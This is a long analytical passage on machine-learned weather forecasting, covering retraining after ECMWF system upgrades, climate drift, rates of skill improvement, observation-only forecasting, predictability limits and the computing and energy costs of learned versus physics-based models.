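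Nobody retrained the older models developed outside ECMWF. ECMWF stopped running Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet, GraphCast and Aurora on the day of the upgrade. Their loss of skill prompted the decision, but ECMWF had other reasons. Pangu-Weather and Aurora do not forecast rain, the developers of GraphCast and FourCastNet had moved on to ensemble models, and several national weather services now publish learned forecasts of their own.

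### How much the age of the training data matters

Polichtchouk and colleagues directly tested the effect of newer training data in the hybrid IFS experiment. They fine-tuned one version of the learned model on ECMWF's analyses for 2016–2023 and another on those for 2016–2020. In forecasts from June 2024 onwards, the version with the newer data made the hybrid up to 10% more skilful than the older version did, with the largest gains in the tropics and the southern hemisphere. Even with the older version, the hybrid consistently beat the ordinary IFS.

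The newer version was fine-tuned on eight years of analyses and the older one on five, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of recent data from the benefit of more data. Changes in the climate probably explain little of the difference, because the model was trained on ERA5 up to 2022 before fine-tuning. Even the version with the shorter fine-tuning period had presumably been trained on recent weather, though not on recent IFS analyses.

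In *UT-GraphCast Hindcast Dataset (1979–2024)*, Sudharsan, Singh and colleagues (2025) used GraphCast to make a fifteen-day forecast for every day of those 46 years. The average error of its two-day forecasts of 500 hPa height showed no significant trend from 1980 to 2023. Forecasts beyond seven days improved slightly over time. They also report that versions of GraphCast trained on data up to 2020 did better in recent years than versions trained on data up to 2017.

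The flat trend does not show that old models keep their lead. All the forecasts started from ERA5, which uses one fixed analysis system, whereas the systems used in daily operations change. Most of the years were also in GraphCast's training data, and the dataset has no physics-based model that improves over time for comparison. Observations became much better between 1980 and 2023, which could have hidden a decline in the model's performance. The comparison of versions is more useful because it suggests that a few years of extra data can help even when the type of analysis stays the same.

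### A warming climate

Learned models can also drift towards the climate of their training years. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (Landsberg and Barnes, 2025) examined land temperature forecasts from Pangu-Weather and a version of FourCastNet for the northern winters from December 2020 to February 2025. The training data for both models centred on the late 1990s.

| Average error, compared with ERA5 | 2 days ahead | 9 days ahead |
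|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | −0.26 °C | −0.07 °C |
| FourCastNet | −0.35 °C | −0.45 °C |

Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet both made forecasts that were too cold, with temperatures that most resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier. The cold bias was stronger in the hottest tenth of the nine-day forecasts, at 0.34 °C for Pangu-Weather and 0.91 °C for FourCastNet. This is consistent with the difficulty learned models have with record heat.

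Old training data may not explain all the bias. The forecasts started from the American GFS analysis, but Landsberg and Barnes scored them against ERA5, so differences between the two datasets could contribute. Pangu-Weather's bias also shrank between day 2 and day 9, whereas a steady drift towards an older climate would make it grow.

The effect on average scores is small. A uniform bias of 0.45 °C accounts for about 1.4% of the RMSE in a forecast with an RMSE of 2.74 °C, like those for the US Midwest at day 5. The true effect may be somewhat greater, because local biases can be larger and partly cancel in a global average, but it is far below the 20% maximum from the change of analysis.

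Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, tested much larger differences in climate. They ran GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and an early version of AIFS for every day of 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049 that was about 1.5 °C warmer than 2023. All three models still made skilful ten-day forecasts, and their temperature errors in 2049 were comparable to those in 2023. One possible reason is that the simulation came from a version of the IFS, whose analyses AIFS and GraphCast were trained to reproduce.

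In the 2049 forecasts, AIFS cooled by 0.04 °C per day, or 0.4 °C over ten days, which is roughly a quarter of the extra warming. If the drift grows in proportion, another 0.3 °C of warming would add less than 0.1 °C to the bias at day 10. Climate change is therefore the slowest of the three causes of decline. Retraining every few years should keep its effect on average scores small, but would help less with forecasts of record-breaking heat.

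### What retraining needs

Retraining a learned model takes only modest computing. Fine-tuning AIFS ENS version 2 took 7,900 training steps, compared with 300,000 for the initial training on ERA5, although each fine-tuning step can take longer because the model runs several forecast steps in a row. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), which describes Nvidia's later ensemble model, reports that the final fine-tuning took eight hours on 256 graphics processors. ECMWF has also shown that it can upgrade a learned model and a physics-based one together.

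Retraining does not always help, however. *CSU-PCAST* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a learned rain model on GFS analyses, to suit it to the starting states it would meet in daily use, made it slightly worse, especially for heavier rain, possibly because it absorbed errors from those analyses. ECMWF's attempt to fine-tune on trial data alone also failed, so fine-tuning needs testing each time.

The harder requirement is data, because ECMWF must run the new assimilation system over past months before it can fine-tune AIFS for an upgrade. Developers elsewhere cannot do this, and ECMWF's *aifs single 2.0*, the model card for version 2, states that the trial analyses used for fine-tuning are not available to users. ECMWF released test output from February 2026, but that gave outsiders less than three months before the switch. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues warn that other organisations that fine-tune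 on ECMWF's analyses can expect similar losses.

The most detailed training data, operational analyses at 9 km resolution, exist for only a limited number of years. In *Improving AIFS Forecast Skill through Fine-Tuning across Spatial Resolutions and Datasets*, Moldovan, Prieto Nemesio and colleagues (2026) report that surface forecasts improved significantly in early tests in which AIFS trained on ERA5 and then on six years of these analyses.

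A centre can reduce the mismatch by producing a reanalysis with its own system. Germany's weather service produced ICON-DREAM this way, and *AICON* (2026) describes the operational learned model trained on it. ERA6 should help ECMWF in the same way. It uses Cycle 49r2, whose scientific changes are all included in Cycle 50r1, so its decades of analyses will be much closer to today's operational analyses than ERA5's are.

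Each of these solutions depends on physics-based modelling. In *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) point out that if that modelling deteriorated, the training data, starting states and benchmarks of learned models would too. They add that even models that forecast from observations alone rely on observational products that contain some physical modelling.

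Even a retrained model can lose some of its lead as the IFS improves. If the parameter tuning that ECMWF plans to introduce in 2027 cuts the IFS ensemble's two-metre temperature error by 10%, as in the tests Haiden reports, a 15% lead for AIFS ENS would shrink to about 6%. Fine-tuning AIFS on the new analyses may recover part of the lost lead, but recovering the rest will require other improvements to AIFS.

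## Whether improvement is now faster, and what limits it

Retraining can stop a learned model from falling behind, but the trend changes only if each new generation improves on the last by more than upgrades to physics-based models used to. Two publications from 2026 differ on whether that is happening. In June, *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting*, by Dueben, Bauer and colleagues, reported that the scores of learned global models were starting to improve more slowly after an initial surge. Bauer also led the 2015 review that made the one-day-per-decade figure well known. In September, *WeatherNext 3* reported medium-range errors about 5% below those of WeatherNext 2 on upper-air variables. Google equates this with a gain of 6 hours of lead time and presents it as a "continued accelerated pace of progress".

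### Six hours in fifteen months

Google published the method behind WeatherNext 2 in June 2025, about 15 months before WeatherNext 3. A gain of 6 hours, or 0.25 days, in 1.25 years gives

0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2 days per year,

or 2 days per decade if Google can sustain it. That would be twice the old rate.

The 5% figure is fairly reliable. Google trained both test versions on data up to the end of 2023 and ran them on the same days of 2024, so easier weather cannot explain the difference. The rate of improvement is much less certain. With errors growing by 15–30% a day, a 5% cut adds 4 to 8 hours of lead time, or 1.3 to 2.7 days per decade.

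The larger problem is that comparing two versions measures only one improvement, which doesn't show how large the next will be. The same calculation can exaggerate progress in physics-based forecasting too. ECMWF's Cycle 49r1 arrived 17 months after Cycle 48r1 and improved medium-range ensemble scores by several percent. If that means 3–5%, the physics-based ensemble was improving at 1.1 to 1.8 days per decade over that period. But Cycle 49r1 was an unusually large upgrade, so there is little reason to expect that rate to continue.

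WeatherNext 3 also differs from its predecessor in several ways, and the 6 hours are their combined result. Each of its networks has 32 processing layers instead of 24, with 1,024 numbers at each mesh point instead of 768. If the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width, each processor is about 2.4 times as large. The training data start in 1959 instead of 1979. The model also takes in satellite images, which its predecessor did not, and the especially large gains in humidity forecasts at middle and upper levels suggest that the images helped.

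Google can repeat only some of these changes. It could build a larger network again, but it can add the newest satellite images only once, and the only ERA5 data left to add are from the 19 years before 1959, which have far fewer observations.

The result also comes from the developer's own test. A team that compares many designs on one year of data can end up choosing one that happens to suit that year, even without training on it. Testing a third generation on several years, preferably by an outside group, would give a much better estimate of the rate of improvement.

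### The leading systems since 2022

A longer series would help, but developers have kept changing what they measure and what they compare it with. The table lists leading systems by the year they first appeared.

| Year | System | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Pangu-Weather | IFS single forecast | 10–15 hours ahead |
| 2022 | GraphCast | IFS single forecast | 7–14% less error in 500 hPa height, or 9–18 hours |
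| 2023 | FuXi | IFS single forecast | 30 hours ahead at the 60% threshold |
| 2023 | GenCast | IFS ensemble | better on 97.2% of measures |
| 2024 | AIFS-CRPS, the research version of AIFS ENS | IFS ensemble | better on most upper-air and surface variables |
| 2025 | WeatherNext 2 | IFS ensemble | roughly 14% lower CRPS for temperature at stations, at short range |
| 2026 | WeatherNext 3 | WeatherNext 2 | about 5% less error in the upper air, or 6 hours |

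Only the last row compares a learned system directly with its predecessor. The other rows compare single forecasts or ensembles with different versions of the IFS, on different variables and thresholds, so a trend line fitted to them would mean little.

Learned models improved very quickly at first. Pinnington's timeline lists a model by Ryan Keisler in February 2022 that was competitive with the American GFS. By November, Pangu-Weather was 10–15 hours ahead of the IFS. If the IFS then led the GFS by about 8 hours, as it led other centres in 2025, the best learned model gained 18 to 23 hours in nine months, a rate of at least ten days per decade.

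A rate of 2 days per decade is much slower than that surge, but double the rate of the forty years before it. Google and Dueben and colleagues could therefore both be right, since Google compares the current rate with the physics-based trend and Dueben and colleagues compare it with the rate in 2022 and 2023.

ECMWF's 2025 comparison provides the best evidence of slowing, because it scored learned models of different ages on the same days. GraphCast (from December 2022) and AIFS Single (in service since February 2025) had almost the same skill at 500 hPa, so the best single forecasts had hardly improved on the traditional score in two years.

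Research had not necessarily stalled. By 2025 the leading developers had moved on to ensembles, and ECMWF had spent part of its effort adding land, cloud and solar variables, which do not improve the 500 hPa score. Single forecasts from models trained on squared error may also have been close to the best that this kind of training allows. No public comparison of ensembles covers GenCast, AIFS ENS and both recent versions of WeatherNext over the same full year. Such a comparison would take few resources and would be the quickest way to settle much of the disagreement.

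### Where further gains could come from

According to Dueben and colleagues, improvement in learned models might slow to the pace of physics-based ones. Most learned models still train on analyses from physics-based systems and start their forecasts from such analyses, and those systems improve in small steps. Using observations directly would reduce this dependence.

Timeliness is one benefit. ECMWF produces a global analysis every six hours and takes several more hours to finish and publish it, so the newest one available is always 6 to 12 hours old. WeatherNext 3 receives satellite images every hour and issues a new forecast each time. For short-range rain forecasts, hourly updates gained 2–3 hours over an identical model restricted to four forecasts a day. This is consistent with the forecast being three hours fresher on average.

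If the analysis is 9 hours old on average, fresher data could add at most 9 hours of forecast skill, a little under four years of progress at the old rate. After that, developers would have to extract more information from the observations. Plenty remains, since most of the observations ECMWF receives never reach the IFS. Using existing satellite data more densely also improves physics-based forecasts. ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 186* (2026) describes trials for Cycle 50r1 in which the assimilation used water vapour readings from geostationary satellites every 75 km instead of every 125 km. Temperature, humidity and wind forecasts improved up to five days ahead.

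Higher resolution should help mainly near the ground. WeatherNext 3 forecasts surface variables on a grid of about 11 km, compared with 28 km for WeatherNext 2. Its lead over WeatherNext 2 shrinks but remains when Google scores both only at the points their grids share, so part of its lead at the surface comes from the finer grid. Finer detail may do little to improve forecasts of the large-scale pattern, since nudging the IFS's smaller waves towards a learned forecast improved upper-air scores by only another 1–2%.

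Larger networks are also more likely to overfit, because the record of past weather is limited. Overfitting to past storms may already explain why WeatherNext 3's cyclone ensembles are too narrow more often than its predecessor's. Better training data would help, but Hersbach and colleagues expect to start publishing ERA6 in late 2027, so models trained on it are unlikely to enter service before 2028.

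### Forecasting from observations alone

ECMWF's AI-DOP (direct observation prediction) project goes furthest in removing the dependence on physics-based analyses. Its model, GraphDOP, uses only observations, both for training and for starting each forecast.

GraphDOP takes in 12 hours of readings from satellites, weather stations, balloons and other instruments. An encoder assigns each reading to the nearest point on a roughly 1° grid. At each point, 1,024 numbers represent the state of the atmosphere, land and ocean. A processor moves this state forward in three-hour steps. A decoder then predicts what an instrument would measure at any location, including places without instruments. To continue the forecast, the model uses its predicted observations as new input.

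ECMWF compared GraphDOP with the IFS, at the same reduced resolution, for June 2022. Both forecasts were scored against direct measurements.

| Variable, northern hemisphere outside the tropics | GraphDOP against the IFS |
|---|---|
| Upper-air temperature, wind and height | about equal for the first 24–36 hours, then worse |
| Two-metre temperature | error of 1.8 °C against 2.4 °C at the start; equal by day 4 |
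| Ten-metre wind | clearly lower error up to day 10 |

The upper-air result matters more for the trend. Matching the IFS for a day means GraphDOP can work out the state of the atmosphere from raw observations about as well as data assimilation can, at least at this coarse resolution. After that, its errors grow faster than those of the IFS, especially for 500 hPa height and for wind near the jet stream. AIFS beats the IFS at the same range, so GraphDOP is further behind the best learned models than behind the IFS.

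The surface result makes GraphDOP look better than it is, because the model trained on station readings and learned to predict them. Its forecasts therefore already include the kind of local correction that post-processing would add to the IFS. The test also covered only one summer month, and ECMWF found higher errors in winter, perhaps partly because the training data lacked snow observations.

GraphDOP has improved quickly. Charts by Pinnington show successive versions from May, June and August 2025 gaining skill, and ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes how the centre is now getting the system to run in real time. But so far it has mostly been catching up with systems that start from an analysis, much as southern hemisphere forecasts once caught up with northern ones. It will affect the trend only if it overtakes those systems.

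Dueben and colleagues consider it an open question whether observations alone contain enough information for that. Data assimilation fills gaps, rejects faulty readings, corrects instrument biases, estimates uncertainty and produces a state in which wind, temperature and pressure are consistent with one another. A model without it has to learn all of this from the observations. WeatherNext 3 instead adds observations to an analysis, which has so far worked better in the medium range.

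### The two-week limit

Even a perfect model with excellent observations might be unable to forecast a particular day's weather more than a few weeks ahead. Meteorologists usually trace this idea to Edward Lorenz, who argued in 1969 that errors in the smallest features of the flow grow fastest and then spread to larger ones.

A simple calculation shows how this produces a limit. Suppose an error needs a time τ to spread from features half the size of a large weather system to the whole system. Suppose also that each step further down in size, to features half as large again, takes only 0.63 times as long, as in ordinary three-dimensional turbulence. However small the features in which the error begins, the total time is never more than

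τ (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = τ / (1 − 0.63) = 2.7 τ.

If τ is five days, the limit is 13.5 days. Each step towards observing smaller features extends the forecast by less than the step before, and the gains add up to a finite total. If every step added the same amount of time, better observations could extend forecasts indefinitely. Much of the dispute over predictability is about which case the atmosphere resembles.

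*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* traces the two-week figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, who found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days. Lorenz's model came later, in 1969, and left out the processes that make mid-latitude storms grow, so it is more useful as an illustration of the argument than as an estimate of the limit.

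Later estimates are somewhat longer. One experiment found that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Experiments that compare two almost identical runs of a high-resolution model give about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. For ensemble averages, which filter out some of the unpredictable detail, the estimate is about 23 days.

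ECMWF's single forecasts now stay useful until day 8 or 9. If the limit of predictability is 15 days, at least six days remain, enough for sixty years of progress at the old rate or thirty at twice that rate. That limit therefore cannot explain a slowdown in 2026. The immediate obstacle is error in the estimate of the atmosphere's starting state. If small errors double every day and a half, cutting the starting error to a tenth would extend useful forecasts by about five days, but no forecasting centre is close to doing that.

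### Do learned models reproduce the growth of tiny errors?

Learned models should not be used to measure the limit until they reproduce the process that causes it. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig tested whether Pangu-Weather does by giving it and ICON, a physics-based model, sets of starting states that differed by large, small or tiny amounts. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with their own models in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026).

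In ICON, tiny differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so making them even smaller gained little time, as Lorenz's argument predicts. In Pangu-Weather, tiny differences grew at the same steady rate as larger ones, so each halving would gain the same amount of time. In a second study, in 2026, Selz and Craig found the same flaw in learned models of very different designs, including GenCast, Aurora and NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physical equations with learned components.

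The finding has limited relevance to today's forecasts, because the errors in their starting conditions are large and the two kinds of model respond similarly to large errors. But using a learned model to estimate the benefits of near-perfect observations would give too high an estimate.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four learned ensembles, including AIFS ENS and GenCast. In all four, the differences between members spread to larger scales over time, as they should. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models struggle with the rapid early growth at small scales, but their evidence for this is thin. At wavelengths of about 400 km, three of the ensembles started with as much spread as the IFS ensemble, which was already at its maximum, so there was no growth to observe. Only NeuralGCM started with much less, and its spread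 did not grow quickly. The experiment also covered only one five-day forecast, from June 2021.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing rapid error growth to training data that leave out small, fast processes. To test this, they used a set of equations with 8 slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of identical design on different amounts of the data. Networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well but did not reproduce the rapid error growth. Networks trained on all the variables at short intervals reproduced something like that growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables had about seven times as much error.

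In a physics-based model, errors in the simulated small-scale features contaminate the larger flow. A learned model can represent the average effect of those features without simulating them, so it avoids much of this contamination. This fits the slower error growth that Magnusson found in AIFS. If it is also the main reason learned models are ahead, that gain has already been made, because developers can stop simulating the small features only once. That would suggest a one-time jump in skill rather than a faster rate of improvement.

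The evidence from real weather is harder to interpret. Huawei released four versions of Pangu-Weather, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one on its own and found that useful skill lasted 9.3 days with the 24-hour step but only 2.0 days with the 1-hour step, where tiny errors also grew much faster. But the 1-hour version has to run 24 times to forecast one day, and each run adds error. It also produced small-scale variations that hardly exist in ERA5. Some of its rapid error growth may therefore come from a fault in the network rather than from a more realistic simulation of the atmosphere.

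Another test supports the result from the simple equations. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to run backwards, from today's weather to yesterday's, and it stayed skilful for 6.5 days into the past. The same design run forwards was skilful for 9.1 days. Running the physical equations backwards fails almost at once, because friction and mixing, which normally smooth out small differences, then amplify them. The network could run backwards only because it had learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

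### A month of skill, with hindsight

Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington asked whether any starting state would let GraphCast follow the real weather for much longer than two weeks.

They began with an ERA5 analysis, ran the 1° version of GraphCast and compared the forecast with what happened. They then calculated how each number in the starting state had affected the error, adjusted all of them slightly and ran the forecast again. Training a network uses the same calculation to adjust its weights, but here the weights stayed fixed. They repeated the process hundreds of times for each start, first fitting two days of weather and then gradually extending the period.

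For 732 start times in 2020, the adjusted initial states cut the mean squared error at day 10 by at least 77% and by 86% on average, with the average equivalent to a 63% cut in RMSE. In a subset of 61 forecasts fitted to 32 days of weather, the anomaly correlation for 500 hPa height stayed above 60% for 27.5 days, about three times as long as in an ordinary forecast. The forecasts kept realistic variation in most fields, so smoothing does not explain the gain. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in an analysis.

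However, each adjustment used the weather that the model was supposed to predict, so these runs were not forecasts in the usual sense. A forecaster would have to wait a month for that information, and by then a new analysis would be far more accurate than day 30 of the adjusted run. The average adjustment over all the cases can be known in advance, and it mostly strengthens the tropical circulation. Adding this average to every starting state lowered the squared error by only 1–2%, equivalent to about an hour of lead time.

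The adjusted states may also compensate for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim started Pangu-Weather from them, its squared error for 500 hPa height fell by at most 21% on average, at day 4, compared with a 62% reduction in GraphCast's overall error. Pangu-Weather's gain was equivalent to roughly half a day of lead time. The test was not entirely fair, since Pangu-Weather uses only one of the two input times and lacks some of the adjusted variables. Even so, most of the benefit seems to have been specific to GraphCast.

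In a second experiment, described in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast's weights separately for each forecast. The improvement was similar to that from adjusting the starting state. Adjusting both also gave similar results, whatever the balance between them. A good fit to later weather therefore does not show whether the error came from the starting state or the model.

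They then used Pangu-Weather as a check, accepting a change to the starting state at each step only if it improved both models' forecasts. If it did not, they could change only GraphCast's weights. The gap between the two models' improvements from the same starting states shrank from 64% to 10%. Corrections that pass this test are more likely to fix real errors in the analysis, although both models were trained on ERA5 and may share some of its faults. If the method holds up, its most practical use may be to improve past analyses, and so the data used to train future models.

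Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect the large-scale flow only weakly, in which case the atmosphere could be predictable for a month or more. Their result fits that explanation, but it would also arise if the atmosphere had a two-week predictability limit and GraphCast did not. Tiny errors don't grow rapidly in GraphCast, so a carefully chosen starting state can keep its forecast accurate for weeks. Repeating the experiment with a high-resolution physics-based model would be a stronger test but would need far more computing.

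### Weeks three and four

Forecasts for the third and fourth weeks estimate whether a whole week will be warmer, wetter or stormier than usual, rather than the weather on a particular day. Some of their skill comes from slow influences such as ocean temperatures and the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical rain and wind that moves eastwards and typically returns every 30 to 60 days. Forecasts at this range can therefore be useful even if daily weather cannot be predicted beyond two weeks. Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Weather Quest* that these forecasts are still difficult because both the starting state and the slow influences provide only limited skill.

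Learned models built for the medium range have no clear lead over physics-based models in sub-seasonal forecasting. *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (de Burgh-Day, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GraphCast and Nvidia's FourCastNetV2 on four-week forecasts starting on the first of every month from 1981 to 2018. In week 1, both were slightly better than the Australian weather bureau's physics-based system. In weeks 3 and 4, they were about as good as a single member of that system's ensemble and worse than the average of its nine members.

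The comparison was unfair to both sides. The learned models had trained on most of those years, which helped them. But they produced single forecasts, and averaging nine forecasts improves the score at long range. They also had no information about the ocean below its surface.

Learned ensembles do better. Lang and colleagues found that AIFS-CRPS had smaller systematic errors than ECMWF's operational system in forecasts two to six weeks ahead and predicted the Madden–Julian Oscillation more skilfully, although it was trained only for short-range accuracy.

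Since August 2025 ECMWF has also run a public contest, the AI Weather Quest, in which teams submit forecasts for weeks 3 and 4 before the weather happens, so the test data can't overlap with the training data. According to ECMWF's *The AI Weather Quest*, the contest scores forecasts by how much they improve on a forecast based on climate records, using a score related to the CRPS that is designed for forecasts in categories.

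A team led by Microsoft won the competition for December 2025 to February 2026, using machine learning to post-process ECMWF's physics-based forecasts (ECMWF, 2026). ECMWF's AIFS team came third for week 3 and fourth for week 4, the best result for a system that used no physics-based forecasts as input. ECMWF's *Newsletter #187* reports that, over the first two rounds, machine learning improved on physics-based models most clearly for rain. For temperature and pressure, only post-processing improved on them. It remained difficult to do better than a forecast based on past climate records.

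At this range, the best results still depend on physics-based forecasts, and there is no sign yet of a jump like the one in the medium range. Learned models built for this range are only starting to appear. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) introduced the centre's first on 4 December 2026, with experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead. ECMWF is continuing the Quest as a long-term benchmark, according to its *Newsletter #188*, so weekly scores from real forecasts will show whether such models can close the gap.

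## What the learned models cost and what they were built on

Physics-based forecasts gained a day of skill per decade while the computers running them became vastly more powerful. The first learned models to rival them were trained for days or weeks on one to a few hundred processors. But their training data came from physics-based forecasting, so the size of the saving depends on whether one counts the resources used to produce that data.

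### Computing power behind the old trend

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares the capacity of NOAA's supercomputers with the average error of its forecasts of daily maximum and minimum temperature. Capacity grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017, with a fitted trend of about 50% a year, or tenfold every five to six years. The average error of three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017.

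They then fitted a straight line to the error against the logarithm of computing power. For three-day forecasts it is

error in °F = 5.00 − 0.33 log₁₀ C,

where C is capacity in billions of calculations per second. At a C of one million, the formula gives an error of 3.0 °F. A machine ten times as powerful would bring it to 2.7 °F, and the next third of a degree (0.2 °C) would take another tenfold increase. The slope is nearly the same for forecasts up to seven days ahead. Steady progress in skill therefore went with exponential growth in computing.

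Computing power accounts for 94% of the variation in the error of three-day forecasts and 73% for seven-day forecasts. These percentages overstate what computers did on their own, partly because Thompson and colleagues count the new methods needed to exploit faster computers as part of the effect. Any other quantity that grew steadily over the same decades, such as the number of satellite observations, would also correlate with forecast error almost as well. Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on experiments, not on this correlation. NOAA tests whether forecasts improve when a calculation runs for longer than the daily schedule allows, and uses the results to justify buying a faster machine. Such tests show that computing power helps, but not that it produced 94% of the improvement.

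Climate models show a similar pattern. Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Earth System Science*, scored 159 of them from five generations and found that error fell by 13.5% with each doubling of estimated computing. At that rate, halving the error of the latest generation would take about 28 times as much computing. They attribute the 13.5% to computing and scientific work together, because the effects of the two cannot be separated.

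At 50% a year, computing power grows almost 60-fold in a decade, the time it took forecasts to gain one day of lead time. At that rate, the third of a day that learned models gained at 500 hPa would have come with a fourfold increase in computing power. Such increases are becoming harder to afford. Dueben and colleagues expect that the next generation of supercomputers, designed mainly for AI, will not automatically give physics-based models more usable computing power for the same money.

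### Small teams and short training runs

Ryan Keisler, working alone and without an institution, built the model that started the surge of 2022 and described it in *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* (2022). He reports that training took five and a half days on one rented graphics processor (GPU) and cost about $370. The larger models that followed cost more. Keisler's model used a coarse 1° grid, but its scores were comparable to those of the leading physics-based models when all were compared at that scale.

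| Model | Authors | Final training run | Estimated energy | First paper | In service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler's model | 1 | 5.5 days on 1 GPU | 37 kWh | February 2022 | research only |
| Pangu-Weather | 6 | four networks, 15–16 days each on 192 GPUs | 62,000 kWh | November 2022 | experimental runs at ECMWF from 2023 |
| GraphCast | 18 | 4 weeks on 32 Google AI processors | 2,900 kWh | December 2022 | NOAA's adapted version, December 2025 |
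| AIFS Single | 16 | about a week on 64 GPUs | 3,000 kWh | May 2024 | February 2025 |

The first three energy figures come from Colfescu and colleagues, who multiplied each chip's rated power by the training time and assumed 70% utilisation. The AIFS figure comes from applying the same method to the hardware that Lang and colleagues describe. All four figures leave out the energy used by cooling and the rest of the computer.

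More training did not guarantee a better model. Training Pangu-Weather took about twenty times as much energy as training GraphCast, but Pangu-Weather was slightly less accurate at 500 hPa. The amount of training also varies widely among newer ensemble models. *U-Cast* (2026) lists one that trained for the equivalent of 45 days on a single older GPU, while the main training run of Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 took 3,328 GPU-days on much faster chips.

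AIFS went from prototype to service in about two years. According to ECMWF's *Machine learning for numerical weather prediction*, prototype work began in 2023 and the first real-time system was running by that October. AIFS Single became operational 16 months later. Two ECMWF scientists, Peter Dueben and Peter Bauer, had published a paper on replacing the whole forecast model with a learned one in 2018, but until 2022 weather centres treated the approach as a testbed rather than a serious alternative.

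The table understates the effort, partly because it counts only authors, not everyone who did the work, and doesn't show how long they worked. In late 2023, Chantry (2023) estimated in *AI models at ECMWF* that the centre's machine learning project had about 15 full-time posts, covering AIFS, hybrid models and forecasting from observations. If each post costs $150,000 a year, two years of the project would cost $4.5 million in staff. At the price Keisler paid per GPU-day, AIFS's week of training would cost about $30,000.

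Second, developers usually report only the final training run, not the failed designs and trial runs. *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications* (Dainelli, Mozaffari and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller AI companies. If AIFS was similar, its development used $130,000 to $310,000 of computing. That is a guess by analogy, because weather modellers have published no such totals. The paper also cites a survey of twelve leading weather and climate models, in which developers gave figures for only the final run of nine models and no figures for the other three.

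Later teams can avoid most of this computing by adapting a published model. Canada's weather service used 37 GPU-days to fit GraphCast to the Canadian analysis, and the adapted model beat the service's operational forecast.

### What one forecast costs

AIFS makes a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on one GPU, including reading and writing the data. The IFS takes about 30 minutes on about 50 nodes of a supercomputer. ECMWF estimates that learned models cut the energy used in making a forecast by a factor of roughly 1,000.

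The chip-power method gives about 0.012 kWh per AIFS forecast. A thousand times that is 12 kWh, which implies that each of the 50 nodes draws about half a kilowatt. That is plausible for a node with 128 processor cores, so the factor of 1,000 is probably the right order of magnitude. A more precise factor would need measurements of energy use, and Colfescu and colleagues found no published measurements for any weather forecasting system, physics-based or learned.

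ECMWF's talks often give a much larger ratio. Pinnington's slides from February 2026 list 180,000 for an IFS forecast, 0.3 for a learned one and 15 billion for ERA5, without units. An earlier talk, Chantry (2025), in *AI for the Earth System*, gives the unit as the System Billing Unit, which ECMWF uses to account for computer time. The 2023 version also converted the figures to dollars: $90 for the IFS forecast, less than one cent for Pangu-Weather, and $7.4 million for the computing for ERA5.

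The 0.3 figure looks too low. Dividing 180,000 by 0.3 gives a 600,000-fold saving, but the same 2025 slide gives an energy saving of only about 1,000-fold. If 180,000 units represent 50 nodes running for 30 minutes, then 0.3 units represent about a seventh of a second on one node. Pangu-Weather, the faster of the two learned models, takes 14 seconds on a GPU to produce a ten-day forecast. At Keisler's rental price, an AIFS forecast costs about 12 cents, roughly 750 times less than the IFS forecast, which is much closer to the energy estimate.

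Part of this saving comes from producing less output. AIFS has a 31 km grid and 13 pressure levels, compared with 9 km and 137 levels for the IFS, and it provides far fewer variables. Thompson and colleagues use the rule that doubling a model's resolution requires eight times as much computing. By that rule, a 31 km IFS would cost about $2.20 per forecast, only 18 times as much as AIFS. The 9 km IFS is still the right comparison for users who want the best large-scale forecast, because AIFS beats it despite the coarser grid. But AIFS is not yet a substitute for the IFS when users need detail in the mountains.

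Training adds a fixed cost that each forecast helps to repay. If every learned forecast replaces an IFS forecast and saves 12 kWh, the training energy is recovered after:

| Model | Forecasts needed | Time at four forecasts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Keisler's model | 3 | 1 day |
| GraphCast | 240 | 2 months |
| AIFS Single | 250 | 2 months |
| Pangu-Weather | 5,200 | 3.5 years |

Running ensembles offsets the energy used in training much sooner, since one 50-member ensemble counts as 50 forecasts. *Diffusion-LAM* (2025) notes that training FourCastNet took about as much energy as a single ten-day physics-based forecast with 50 members. *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models* (Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that learned models use 21 to 1,273 times less energy than a physics-based one over a year, including training. Those ratios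 are more favourable than the table implies for Pangu-Weather, probably because they assume more forecasts a year or a physics-based forecast that uses more energy.

### What the small teams did not pay for

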